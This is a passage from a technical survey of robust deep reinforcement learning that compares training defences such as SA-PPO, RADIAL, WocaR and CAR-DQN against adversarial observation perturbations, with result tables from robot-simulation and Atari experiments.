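The penalties also sum over the states the agent visited, whereas the theorem takes the maximum over all states. A low penalty during training therefore does not show that the right-hand side of the theorem is small. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, class these penalties as empirical defences and note that researchers have since designed attacks specifically against defences of this kind.

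### Finding the worst nearby observation

Each penalty contains an inner maximisation over B(s). For PPO, plain gradient ascent cannot move if it starts at the true state, because the KL divergence has its minimum of zero at ŝ = s and its gradient there is also zero. For example, if a policy has mean 2s and σ = 0.5, shifting the observation by δ gives a KL divergence of 8δ², with gradient 16δ. A gradient step of any size from δ = 0 therefore leaves δ unchanged, but at δ = 0.001 the gradient already points away from s, and it grows as the search moves outwards.

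Zhang and colleagues solved this with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds a little random noise to every gradient step:

ŝ^(k+1) = Π( ŝ^(k) + η ∇R(ŝ^(k)) + √(2ηT) · ξ )

Here R is the quantity to maximise, η is the step size, T is a temperature that sets the amount of noise, ξ is a standard normal random vector, and Π moves the result back into B(s). The first step is only noise, which pushes the search off the flat point, and the gradient guides the search from the second step onwards. The published formula has a minus sign before the gradient, although the search is meant to maximise R.

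Anyone reproducing the method also has to decide whether the noise setting is a temperature or an inverse temperature. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses an inverse temperature β, but they describe their value of 10⁻⁵ as a temperature. On Hopper, with ε = 0.075 and steps of ε/10, a temperature of 10⁻⁵ produces noise of about 0.0004 per step, which is small relative to ε. An inverse temperature of 10⁻⁵ would produce noise of about 39 per step, more than 500 times ε, and the search would be random.

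SA-DQN can use ordinary PGD instead, because the margin between two Q values normally has a non-zero gradient at the true state.

SGLD and PGD tend to underestimate the penalty because a short search may miss the worst observation. The network can then score well in training but remain sensitive to a change that the search did not find. Output bounds, which the next section covers, instead overestimate how far the output can move.

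The extra training time depends on the task. SA-PPO used ten SGLD steps per state and SA-DDPG five, but the robots' networks are small, and the simulator often accounts for most of the running time. Atari networks are larger, and training a DQN for 6 million frames on one 1080 Ti graphics card took about 40 hours with the penalty, compared with about 15 without it.

Zhang and colleagues also introduced the penalty gradually. They raised SA-PPO's perturbation budget from zero to its final value over the first three quarters of training. SA-DDPG trained without the penalty for the first million of its two million steps, and SA-DQN for the first 1.5 million of its 6 million. An agent that has not yet learned the task has little to gain from a smooth policy, since the easiest smooth policy always takes the same action.

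### Results in the 2020 experiments

The next table compares undefended agents with agents trained by the same algorithm plus the penalty. Each cell gives the natural reward followed by the reward under attack. The attack is the strongest of five for PPO and DDPG, and ten-step PGD for DQN. Training used SGLD to solve the inner maximisation for the robots and PGD for the Atari games.

| Algorithm and task | ε (l_∞) | Undefended | With the penalty |
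|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 |
| PPO, Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 |
| PPO, Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| DDPG, Ant | 0.2 | 1,487 / 142 | 2,186 / 2,007 |
| DDPG, Hopper | 0.075 | 3,302 / 606 | 3,068 / 1,609 |
| DDPG, Inverted Pendulum | 0.3 | 1,000 / 92 | 1,000 / 423 |
| DDPG, Reacher | 1.5 | −4.4 / −27.9 | −5.4 / −12.1 |
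| DDPG, Walker2d | 0.05 | 1,870 / 790 | 3,318 / 1,210 |
| DQN, Pong | 1/255 | 21 / −21 | 21 / 21 |
| DQN, Freeway | 1/255 | 34 / 0 | 34 / 24 |
| DQN, Bank Heist | 1/255 | 1,308 / 56 | 1,245 / 1,006 |

The penalty raised the reward under attack on all eleven tasks, which adversarial training had not done, but the size of the effect varied widely. The Humanoid agent kept 92% of its natural reward under attack, while the PPO agent on Hopper kept 40%. On Walker2d with DDPG, the improvement from 790 to 1,210 is smaller than the standard deviation between episodes, which was almost 1,000 for both agents.

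Luck in training is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Each DDPG figure comes from the agent with the median reward under attack among 11 training runs. Across at least 15 PPO runs per robot, the median and both quartiles of the reward under attack were higher with the penalty.

On Humanoid, the penalty also raised the natural reward by about a quarter. This environment is difficult to train in, and its observations have 376 dimensions. Plain PPO reached a reward of only about 2,000 with the hyperparameters that Zhang and colleagues first took from earlier work, and about 5,000 after they retuned it. SA-PPO scored about as well with the original settings as with the new ones, so the penalty seems to make training less sensitive to hyperparameters.

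SA-PPO protected agents less well against RS than against MAD, which maximises the same change in the action distribution that SA-PPO penalises. Under MAD, the SA-PPO agent kept 85% of its natural reward on Hopper and 97% on Walker2d. Under RS, which looks for harmful actions rather than large changes, the same agents kept 40% and 53%. Testing the Walker2d agent only with MAD would have made it seem almost immune. The penalty had made the possible changes in action smaller, but RS could still find small changes that did serious harm over an episode.

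### The cost in natural reward, and the limit of a heavier penalty

Zhang and colleagues retested SA-PPO in 2021 with a learned adversary, which lowered its reward more than any of the earlier attacks had. On Ant, the lowest reward was 3,412 under the earlier attacks and 2,511 under the learned adversary. On Walker2d, it fell from 3,668 to 2,908.

On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's reward under the strongest attack was 3,028, compared with −660 for plain PPO, but its reward without an attack was 3,632, about half of plain PPO's 7,117. If some episodes are free of attack and the rest face the strongest one, SA-PPO has a higher average reward only when at least 49% of episodes are attacked. On Ant, the threshold is 29%. On Hopper and Walker2d, SA-PPO's reward without an attack was at least as high as plain PPO's.

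Part of this loss of natural reward comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose κ. Among values between 10⁻⁶ and 1, they kept the one whose median agent had the highest reward under the worst attack, without considering natural reward. A smaller κ might have preserved more speed on HalfCheetah but made the agent somewhat less robust.

Increasing κ does not improve robustness indefinitely, however. On Hopper, no value of κ that Zhang and colleagues tried made SA-PPO as robust as their agents trained against a learned adversary. At κ = 1, SA-PPO's reward without an attack fell to 1,436, less than the 1,772 that the agent combining a learned adversary, memory and a regulariser earned under the best attack.

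This supports the conclusion from the gridworld that smoothness alone does not make a fragile policy robust. Past a certain point, training can reduce the penalty further only by making the robot respond less to how far it is actually leaning, and the robot then hops badly with or without an attack.

### SR2L: smoothness as a training aid

Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, developed nearly the same penalty at the same time, but their aim was to help agents learn from less data. In a simulated robot, the physical state changes smoothly, so similar states usually call for similar actions. Penalising abrupt changes in action rules out many erratic policies that the agent would otherwise have to learn to avoid. They named the method SR2L (smooth regularized reinforcement learning) and treated robustness to measurement errors as an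 added benefit.

They tested three versions:

- For TRPO, the penalty is the Jeffreys divergence between the action distributions at s and ŝ. This is the average of the KL divergence in each direction.
- For DDPG's policy network, the penalty is the squared distance between the two actions, ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖².
- For DDPG's critic, the penalty is (Q(s, a) − Q(ŝ, a))², with the recorded action a held fixed.

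The TRPO version is close to SA-PPO. When two normal distributions have the same covariance, their KL divergence is the same in both directions, so the Jeffreys divergence equals it. If all components of the action also have the same variance, the two penalties differ only by a constant factor, which the weight absorbs. The DDPG version differs more, because it penalises the squared distance, whereas SA-DDPG penalises the distance itself. If one change is half the size of another, halving it reduces SA-DDPG's penalty by half as much, but reduces the squared penalty by only a quarter as much. The squared penalty therefore gives little incentive to reduce changes that are already small.

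The critic version protects less well against observation attacks because it makes the value of each fixed action change smoothly with the observation, but the best action can still change abruptly. Suppose torques of −1 and +1 both have values of about 10 in some state. If a small change in the observation moves these values by 0.1 in opposite directions, the critic is still smooth, but the best torque may jump from one extreme to the other.

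Shen and colleagues avoided the flat point at ŝ = s by starting the inner search from a random perturbation and then taking ten projected gradient steps. This is simpler than SGLD because it adds noise only once. They trained ten policies per method and task, each for 500,000 steps. Their learning curves show higher average rewards than plain TRPO on all four robots, and less variation between training runs. The DDPG versions brought similar improvements.

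Their results on HalfCheetah seem to conflict with the loss of natural reward under SA-PPO, probably because the two groups tuned the penalty for different purposes. Shen and colleagues searched over budgets from 0.00001 to 0.1 and presented the penalty as a way to learn faster. Zhang and colleagues fixed the budget at 0.15 and chose the weight that gave the most reward under attack. A mild penalty can help an agent learn, but one strong enough to withstand a large attack can prevent it from running at full speed. The base algorithms and observation scaling also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole gap.

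Shen and colleagues tested SR2L's robustness on Swimmer and HalfCheetah against only random noise and the perturbation that most changed the policy's output. In both tests, the reward of the SR2L agents fell more slowly than that of the plain agents as the disturbance grew. The second test is essentially MAD, the attack under which Zhang and colleagues' penalised agents also looked strongest. Shen and colleagues did not try an attack that searched for harmful actions, so their results probably overstate how well SR2L would withstand one.

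### Teams of agents

ERNIE, a 2023 method, extends this approach to multi-agent reinforcement learning, where one agent's mistake can hinder the others. It penalises changes in each agent's policy when that agent's observation changes slightly.

Adv-PPO, from *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (May 2026), applies the SA-PPO penalty to a team of path-finding agents. All agents use copies of one network. Each sees only a small window around itself, showing obstacles, other agents and a hint about the direction of its goal. If an attack makes one agent turn into another's path, the second has to wait, and the whole team can jam.

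Adv-PPO has two smoothness penalties. One uses PGD to find the perturbation that most changes the action probabilities, and penalises the KL divergence from the clean probabilities. The other penalises the same divergence for a single random perturbation, which needs no search and covers the average case. Both hold the clean probabilities fixed, so the gradient moves the perturbed output towards the clean output without directly moving the clean output towards the perturbed one. As in SA-PPO, the main penalty starts at zero and grows once the agents have begun to learn the task.

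A frozen network supplies the training perturbations because an earlier attempt to compute them against the current policy failed. Within a few rounds, the policy's entropy, which measures how random its actions are, fell below 0.2 nats. The maximum for five actions is about 1.6 nats, so the agents had almost stopped exploring.

MACER fine-tunes the trained network with a third penalty. It adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to each observation many times and measures the share p of noisy copies for which the agent still prefers its usual action. If an agent averages its decisions over this noise, its preferred action cannot change within an l_2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At p = 0.9 the radius is about 1.28σ. MACER penalises radii below a target. The deployed agents do not average over the noise, so MACER gives them no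 certificate.

The table shows results for four agents on 8 × 8 grids. Success is the share of agents that reach their goals in time. The last column gives the lowest success rate over 21 attack settings.

| Method | Success without attack | Lowest success under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 95.8% | 2.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Adv-PPO with MACER | 95.0% ± 0.8 | 77.5% ± 6.0 |

The gain over plain PPO is large, and performance without an attack barely drops. MACER adds 18 percentage points in the worst setting but only 2.4 on average over all 21 settings, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 4.9. The same penalty ruined the success rate without an attack when applied in a separate distillation step after training, so its benefit depends on agents continuing to learn from their own experience.

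We cannot tell from these figures how much the smoothness penalties contributed, because Adv-PPO also trains on perturbed observations and selects the version of the network that does best under attack. The attacks are also milder than those in the 2021 retest of SA-PPO. They are FGSM, PGD and three kinds of random sensor error, none of which is chosen for its effect on later steps. The observations contain only zeros and ones, and the attacker must keep every value within that range, so it can only lower ones and raise zeros. An adversary trained to jam the team over a whole episode might find weaknesses that these attacks miss, as the learned adversary did with SA-PPO on Ant.

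## Training on computed bounds of the network's outputs

A gradient search through B(s) can miss the worst observation, so several defences instead compute lower and upper bounds on each network output that hold for every observation in B(s). Training then penalises the network for any harmful behaviour that these bounds do not rule out.

### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest such calculation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries an interval through the network one layer at a time. Each input x starts as the interval from x − ε to x + ε. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns the midpoints m and half-widths r of its inputs into

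m′ = Wm + b and r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. Most networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval.

Take a network with inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2 and a single hidden unit, ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). The value of action a, Q_a, equals this unit, so it is 0.8. The value of action b, Q_b, is always 0.6, and the agent therefore picks a. The half-width of Q_a is (2 + 1)ε = 3ε, which gives these ranges:

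- At ε = 0.1, Q_a lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Part of this range is below 0.6, so the action may flip.
- At ε = 0.05, Q_a lies between 0.65 and 0.95. The whole range is above 0.6, so no attack can flip the action.

The range is exact in this small network, since the observation (0.4, 0.3) gives Q_a = 0.5. In larger networks it is usually too wide. For example, ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 0.1) is always 0.1 when x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6. IBP computes a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the first term and 0.3 to 0.5 for the second, then subtracts the ranges as if the terms could vary independently, which gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3.

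The excess grows with depth. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 3, four layers can multiply the half-width by 81. A change of one grey level, 1/255, then becomes a half-width of 0.32 at the output, which may be more than the gap between the outputs for the best two actions.

IBP is the crudest of the methods called convex relaxations. Tighter ones enclose each ReLU between straight lines and track how every unit depends on the inputs. In the example above, both ReLUs receive only positive numbers, so they act as straight lines, the two x₁ terms cancel, and the method returns exactly 0.1. When a ReLU's input can have either sign, the bounds remain somewhat loose. For inputs between −0.2 and 0.6, the upper line gives 0.15 at zero, where the ReLU itself gives 0. CROWN-IBP, used in the most robust versions of SA-DQN, computes intervals for the inner layers and tighter bounds for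 the outputs.

Loose bounds can still be useful in training, because training pushes the network's weights towards values for which the simple bound calculation is accurate enough. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, point out that image classifiers trained on such bounds end up with far more certified predictions, even when the same bounds are too loose to certify an ordinary network.

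### What the action certification rate measures

The bounds can also be used to evaluate a trained agent. At each step of an episode, a program checks whether the lower bound on the chosen action's value exceeds the upper bound on every other action's value. If it does, no observation in B(s) can change the action. The action certification rate is the share of visited steps that pass this check. In the small network above, the step passes at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.1.

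If every step passes, the attacker cannot alter the episode, so the reward under attack equals the natural reward. But if even one step fails, the pass rate alone does not guarantee any level of reward, because a single changed action can lead to states where the rate has not been measured.

A low rate may reflect either a fragile agent or a loose calculation, so the zero rate of Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent does not show that it was vulnerable. An agent can also have a high rate and still choose poor actions. One of Oikarinen and colleagues' Freeway agents had a rate of 1.000 but scored 21.75 at every budget they tried, while an undefended agent scores about 34 without an attack. The constant score suggests that the agent had stopped responding to the screen.

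The rate makes sense only for discrete actions, since almost any change in an observation slightly alters a continuous torque. It also describes only the tested episodes. Training on bounds provides no certificate for states the agent has not yet encountered, so Oikarinen and colleagues decline to call it a "certified defense".

### RS-DQN: a robust student of an ordinary network

In *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019) used these bounds to train Atari agents. Adversarial training damages a DQN when errors on perturbed observations enter its own learning targets. To avoid this, their system, RS-DQN, splits the agent into two networks. A Q network learns values in the usual way, while a student network learns to choose the same actions as the Q network, and only the student undergoes robust training.

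1. The student plays the game, and the program stores its steps in the replay buffer.
2. The Q network updates on a batch of these steps with the ordinary DQN loss.
3. The student updates on the same states, with the Q network's preferred action as the correct label.

The third step turns robust training into a classification problem, which researchers already knew how to handle. The student's loss mixes two terms:

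λ · (error on the true observation) + (1 − λ) · (worst error that the interval bounds allow)

A further term keeps the two networks' estimates of the state's value close. Both networks use a "duelling" design, in which Q(s, a) is the sum of the state's value and the action's advantage. The state's value is the same for every action and cancels when the agent compares actions, so only the advantages need bounds. Fischer and colleagues found this design particularly important for training on bounds.

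They trained each agent for 4 million frames and measured the largest ε, in grey levels, at which the bounds could prove that the action would not change. The table gives averages over 15 games.

| Game | Score, plain DQN | Score, RS-DQN | Largest provable ε, RS-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 32.5 | 2.03 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 154 | 1.37 |
| Pong | 20.2 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | 90.5 | 1.38 |
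| Road Runner | 9,407 | 5,167 | 1.23 |

For plain DQN the provable ε was at most 0.001 grey levels. Fischer and colleagues describe RS-DQN's scores as slightly lower than plain DQN's, which is accurate for Freeway and Boxing but not for Pong or Road Runner. They also conclude from an average provable ε above 1 that a change of one grey level cannot affect the action, but an average does not establish this for every frame. In Pong, where the average is 1.08, many frames may be below 1.

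RS-DQN also has a version in which the student trains on PGD perturbations instead of bounds. It scored 15.9 in Pong and 9,293 in Road Runner under four-step PGD, so separating the two networks helped ordinary adversarial training too. The RS-DQN scores that Oikarinen and colleagues quote as a baseline come from this PGD version, so they don't measure training on bounds. They also come from agents that an attacker had disturbed during training, which scored only 5,753 in Road Runner under attack.

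### RADIAL: penalising overlap between actions

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, needs no student. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss:

training loss = κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · L_adv

For a DQN, L_adv measures how far the bounds of different actions overlap. Let a be the recorded action, y any other action, and D_y the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or zero if it does not. Q_low and Q_up are the lower and upper limits over B(s). The term is

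L_adv = Σ_y D_y · max{ 0, Q_up(s, y) − Q_low(s, a) + D_y/2 }

In the small network, D_b is 0.2. At ε = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.04. At ε = 0.05 the action can no longer flip, but the penalty is still 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.65 + 0.1) = 0.01 because RADIAL also requires a margin of half the true difference between the actions. Multiplying by D_y makes the penalty very small when two actions have nearly equal values, even if their bounds overlap. This partly answers an objection to SA-DQN, whose penalty ignores how much value would be lost if the action changed.

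SA-DQN instead requires the same margin everywhere. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this distorts the values it learns. If the true values of two actions differ by 0.2 and the penalty requires a gap of 1, the network can meet this requirement only by overestimating one action's value or underestimating the other's. In a Freeway episode, SA-DQN consistently overestimated its future reward, and RADIAL's errors were smaller.

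RADIAL's margin strongly affects robustness in some games. Oikarinen and colleagues chose a margin of one half without tuning it, then tried a quarter and three quarters. In Road Runner, the score under PGD at ε = 1/255 fell from 44,445 to 15,135 with the smaller margin and to 4,870 with the larger one. With the larger margin, the agent scored the same with and without an attack, so it had probably learned a simple policy that barely used its input.

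The overlap penalty needs a finite list of actions, so RADIAL-PPO, the version for robots, uses a different loss. PPO raises the probability of recorded actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. RADIAL-PPO does the same, but uses the least favourable probability that the bounds allow. Suppose the bounds place the policy's mean torque between 0.1 and 0.4, and the recorded torque was 0.3. If 0.3 turned out well, the loss is computed with a mean of 0.1, which makes 0.3 least likely. If it turned out badly, the loss is computed with a mean of 0.3, which makes it most likely. The resulting loss is never lower than the true loss under any perturbation in B(s).

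Oikarinen and colleagues also tried a similar upper bound on the DQN loss. It did worse than the overlap penalty in all four games, and scored only 4,240 under attack in Road Runner. An upper bound on the loss is therefore not necessarily a good training objective, since much of the bound may come from perturbations that would not change the agent's choice.

RADIAL-PPO was also trained on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. On unseen levels of Fruitbot at ε = 1/255, it scored 26.1 under PGD, compared with 22.5 for plain PPO, and the two scored the same without an attack. On unseen levels of Jumper, the two scored the same under attack, but on the training levels RADIAL-PPO's reward without an attack was about a quarter lower than plain PPO's.

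### WocaR: the worst-case value without an attacker

An attack that barely changes a policy's actions can still do serious harm if the agent is near a dangerous state, such as the edge of a cliff. ATLA addresses this by training an adversary that plans ahead. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed WocaR, which estimates how much harm such an adversary could do, without training one.

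Since a false observation does harm only through the action it provokes, the adversary's choice of observation amounts to a choice among actions. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that some observation in B(s) would make the agent take. The agent's expected return under the strongest attack from the next step onwards, Q_w, then satisfies

Q_w(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min_{a′ ∈ A_adv(s′)} Q_w(s′, a′) ]

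A network called the worst-attack critic learns Q_w from steps the agent has already recorded, so the method needs no extra episodes. The bounds determine the set A_adv, which includes an action if its upper bound exceeds the lower bound of every other action. Because the bounds are too wide, the set may include actions that no attack can provoke, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, and three actions have worst-case values of 10, 6 and −50 at the next state. If an attack can provoke only the first two, Q_w is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. If loose bounds add the third action to the set, the estimate becomes 1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −44.

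WocaR uses the critic in two ways. It rewards the policy for choosing actions with a high Q_w as well as a high ordinary value, which steers the agent away from the cliff. It also adds SA-PPO's or SA-DQN's smoothness penalty, multiplied by a weight for each state. In a DQN, the weight is the difference between the highest and lowest Q values, so WocaR gives little weight to the harmless moves in Pong that SA-DQN penalises in full.

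In theory, Q_w is a lower bound on the true worst case, but the trained version is only an estimate. For robots, the set of actions is a box between two limits, and WocaR searches it with 50 steps of gradient descent, which may not find the worst action. The critic is also a neural network and has its own errors. Liang and colleagues show that the critic's estimate rises and falls with the agent's actual reward under PA-AD, though on a different scale.

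The paper is inconsistent about how the robot version computes its bounds. The algorithm listing names IBP, but the list of training settings names PGD. A PGD search can only find bounds that are too narrow, so if the robot version used it, the estimate could be too optimistic. The listing for the DQN version also seems to contain a mistake. Its formula gives all the weight to the worst-case value for the first 2 million steps, but the stated schedule is meant to introduce that value gradually.

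### Results on simulated robots

Liang and colleagues compared the methods at the budgets used in earlier sections. Each cell gives the natural reward, the reward under MAD, and the lowest reward across five attacks, including PA-AD and the learned attack of Zhang and colleagues.

| Method | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Ant, ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | 3,705 / 2,652 / 856 | 4,487 / 3,668 / 1,042 | 3,632 / 3,624 / 2,512 | 4,292 / 4,662 / −1,296 |
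| RADIAL-PPO | 3,740 / 3,214 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 4,494 / 1,395 | 4,724 / 3,994 / 2,674 | 5,076 / 4,777 / 1,544 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,616 / 3,541 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 4,177 / 2,722 | 6,032 / 5,850 / 4,269 | 5,596 / 5,284 / 3,164 |

Under MAD, RADIAL looks nearly as robust as WocaR on Hopper and more robust on Walker2d. Under the strongest attack, WocaR earns about 60% to 105% more reward than RADIAL, depending on the robot. RADIAL's training, like SA-PPO's, limits the kind of change that MAD searches for. WocaR's training also accounts for later steps.

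Oikarinen and colleagues had tried a more far-sighted attack on RADIAL. They learned a model of each robot's movements and perturbed observations to push the robot off its predicted path three steps later. This did about as much damage as MAD, leaving a reward of 3,439 on Hopper. They noted that an attack designed to make the robot fail, rather than just deviate, might be stronger, as PA-AD later proved to be.

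The training budgets probably differed on Walker2d. RADIAL's natural rewards in the table almost exactly match those in Oikarinen and colleagues' paper on three robots, so Liang and colleagues seem to have tested the same agents. The Walker2d agent in that paper was trained at ε = 0.075, and this larger budget may have helped or hurt its performance at ε = 0.05.

WocaR used about 2 million training steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, half as many as RADIAL and less than half as many as ATLA. Liang and colleagues also report that the Walker2d agent trained with PA-ATLA hops on one leg, possibly because it adapted to its particular adversary, while WocaR's agent lowers its body, as a person might on a slippery floor.

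### CAR-DQN: robustness inside the ordinary loss

SA-DQN, RADIAL and WocaR all add a robustness term to the ordinary loss and have to balance the two. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the ordinary loss itself. Its method, CAR-DQN, is based on the claim that the best policy without an attack is usually also the best one under attack. A later section examines this claim.

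If that claim holds, a fragile DQN must have learned its values badly. Li and colleagues argue that the usual loss allows this because it averages errors. A Q function that is right almost everywhere but badly wrong in very thin spikes has an average error close to zero. If the spikes are less than ε apart, the attacker can always reach one. A loss based on the largest error would not permit such spikes.

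For each recorded step i, CAR-DQN therefore computes the worst error over the perturbation set:

e_i = max_{ŝ ∈ B(s_i)} | r_i + γ max_{a′} Q̂(s′_i, a′) − Q(ŝ, a_i) |

The target uses the true states because the environment responds to those. In the small network at ε = 0.1, if the target for action a is 0.8, the computed range of 0.5 to 1.1 gives a worst error of 0.3. The loss is a weighted sum of these worst errors over the batch, with each error e_i weighted in proportion to exp(e_i/λ). For errors of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 and λ = 1, the weights are about 0.11, 0.16 and 0.73. With a very small λ, almost all the weight would fall on the largest error, and with a very large λ, the three weights would be nearly equal.

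Li and colleagues compare norms to support their claim that the largest error is the right target. Agents trained on the average error, or on the average squared error, scored zero in Road Runner under attack, while CAR-DQN scored 48,230. But CAR-DQN differs from these agents both in emphasising large errors and in including perturbed observations in its loss. In a separate test that kept the perturbations but weighted all errors in the batch equally, the score was still 36,760. In Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist, equal weights lowered the score under attack by at most 7%. Most of the robustness therefore comes from including perturbed observations, and emphasising large errors adds a smaller gain.

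*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (February 2025) extends the approach to PPO as CAR-PPO. It repeats a caveat from the 2024 work about substituting true states in the target. The correct target for a perturbed observation may differ from the target for the true state by up to some amount d, so if the training loss is t, the real loss is between |t − d| and t + d. With d = 0.3 and t = 0.1, the real loss is between 0.2 and 0.4. Training t to zero would bring the real loss to 0.3, which could be an increase. This is a reason to use measured performance, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. Adv-PPO's MACER penalty, from 2026, also trains on a certified quantity, but without computing bounds.

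### Results on Atari games

Li and colleagues trained all the DQN methods starting from the same undefended network, at ε = 1/255. In the table's second column, "PGD" marks methods that search for the worst observation during training, and "bounds" marks methods that compute limits on the network's outputs. In Pong, every defended agent scored 21 with and without an attack, so the agents differ only in certification rate.

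| Method | Training | Pong, certification rate | Bank Heist, natural / PGD attack | Bank Heist, certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | none | 0 | 1,317 / 22 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | PGD | 0 | 1,249 / 966 | 0 |
| CAR-DQN | PGD | 0 | 1,307 / 1,243 | 0 |
| SA-DQN | bounds | 1.000 | 1,236 / 1,232 | 0.991 |
| RADIAL-DQN | bounds | 0.898 | 1,342 / 1,342 | 0.982 |
| WocaR-DQN | bounds | 0.979 | 1,315 / 1,312 | 0.987 |
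| CAR-DQN | bounds | 0.986 | 1,350 / 1,348 | 0.974 |

SA-DQN and CAR-DQN each have a version trained with PGD and a version trained on bounds. For both methods, switching from PGD to bounds raised the reward under attack and increased the certification rate from zero to nearly one. The differences among the four methods trained on bounds are much smaller. CAR-DQN scores 6 points higher than RADIAL under attack, but CAR-DQN's own score differs by 9 points between two tables in the same paper.

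The methods differ more clearly on Road Runner. Under PGD attack, SA-DQN scored 20,482 when trained with PGD and 44,960 when trained on bounds, while CAR-DQN scored 43,286 and 48,230 respectively. RADIAL scored 44,445 in Oikarinen and colleagues' own tests.

Liang and colleagues report much lower scores for SA-DQN and RADIAL at the same budget. In Freeway, PA-AD lowered SA-DQN from 30.0 to 20.1, RADIAL from 33.1 to 18.5, and WocaR from 31.2 to 24.9. SA-DQN's drop is hard to reconcile with the certification rate of 1.000 that Li and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues report for it in Freeway at ε = 1/255. At that rate, no attack can change any action, or at most one or two after rounding, so the score should not fall by a third. The most likely explanation is that the groups tested different agents, since Li and colleagues note that WocaR's code sets up the games differently. WocaR's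 lead under PA-AD may be real, but it does not show that the other groups' SA-DQN agents were vulnerable.

### Raising the budget slowly, and the cost in time

Like SA-PPO, all these methods start with ε near zero and raise it during training. If training started at the full ε, the untrained network's output intervals would be so wide that every action's interval would overlap with every other's, and the agent could reduce the penalty most easily by ignoring its input.

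For RS-DQN, Fischer and colleagues raised ε linearly from 0 to 1/255 between frames 500,000 and 4 million, and shifted the loss from ordinary to robust over the same period. The later DQN comparisons start from a network trained for 6 million steps without a defence. Robust training then lasts 4.5 million steps, with ε rising along a smooth curve for the first 4 million and staying at 1/255 for the rest. RADIAL-PPO trains robots normally for about 1 million steps and robustly for 3 million, with ε growing exponentially at first and then linearly. WocaR also phases in its worst-case term, giving it no weight for the first 2 million steps of DQN training.

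On identical hardware, Li and colleagues measured about 12 hours of robust training for RADIAL, 14 for CAR-DQN, 20 for WocaR and 27 for SA-DQN. Liang and colleagues, who trained for 6 million frames, measured 17 hours for RADIAL, 18 for WocaR and 35 for SA-DQN. SA-DQN was the slowest in both comparisons, but the results for WocaR, which Li and colleagues had to reimplement, differ.

SA-DQN takes longer partly because it depends on the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds. When Oikarinen and colleagues trained it with plain IBP, it still worked in Pong at ε = 1/255 but scored zero in Bank Heist even without an attack. Tighter bounds describe a trained network more accurately, but they do not necessarily improve training. RADIAL works with plain IBP, and tighter bounds did not improve it. In Road Runner, they lowered its score under attack from 44,445 to 34,160.

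### Networks with a built-in limit

Instead of computing how far the outputs might move, a designer can build a network whose outputs cannot move far. A function f is Lipschitz with constant L under the l_∞ norm if

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · max_i |x_i − y_i|

for all inputs x and y. With L = 1, a perturbation within ε moves each action's score by at most ε. In the worst case the best action's score falls by ε and a rival's rises by ε, so the choice cannot change while the gap between them is more than 2ε. A gap of 0.2 therefore protects the action against any ε below 0.1, and checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network.

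Li and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Nie and colleagues that builds agents in this way from SortNet, an architecture whose layers sort their inputs and combine them. If every input to a layer moves by at most ε, every sorted value also moves by at most ε. So does a weighted sum of the sorted values, if the absolute weights add up to no more than 1. The limit therefore holds for the whole network at any depth, whereas an interval passing through an ordinary network can widen at each layer. Training doesn't require an attacker or a search for bad observations.

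The limit applies everywhere, including places where the agent ought to react sharply. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and L = 1, no action's score can differ by more than 1 between any two screens. Multiplying the scores by 10 lets them differ by up to 10, but it also raises L to 10 and the gap needed to protect an action to 20ε. The network can protect an action only by scoring it clearly higher than the alternatives, and near a boundary where the right action changes, it cannot do this on both sides.

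## How defended agents are tested and how the results have been revised

An agent that outputs continuous torques has no useful action certification rate, so researchers judge a defended robot by the reward it keeps under attack. This reward is only an upper limit on the robot's worst-case reward, because another attack within the same budget may reduce it further. Since 2020, stronger attacks have lowered many published scores at unchanged budgets, in one case from 3,412 to −1,296.

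### Why an attack can fail

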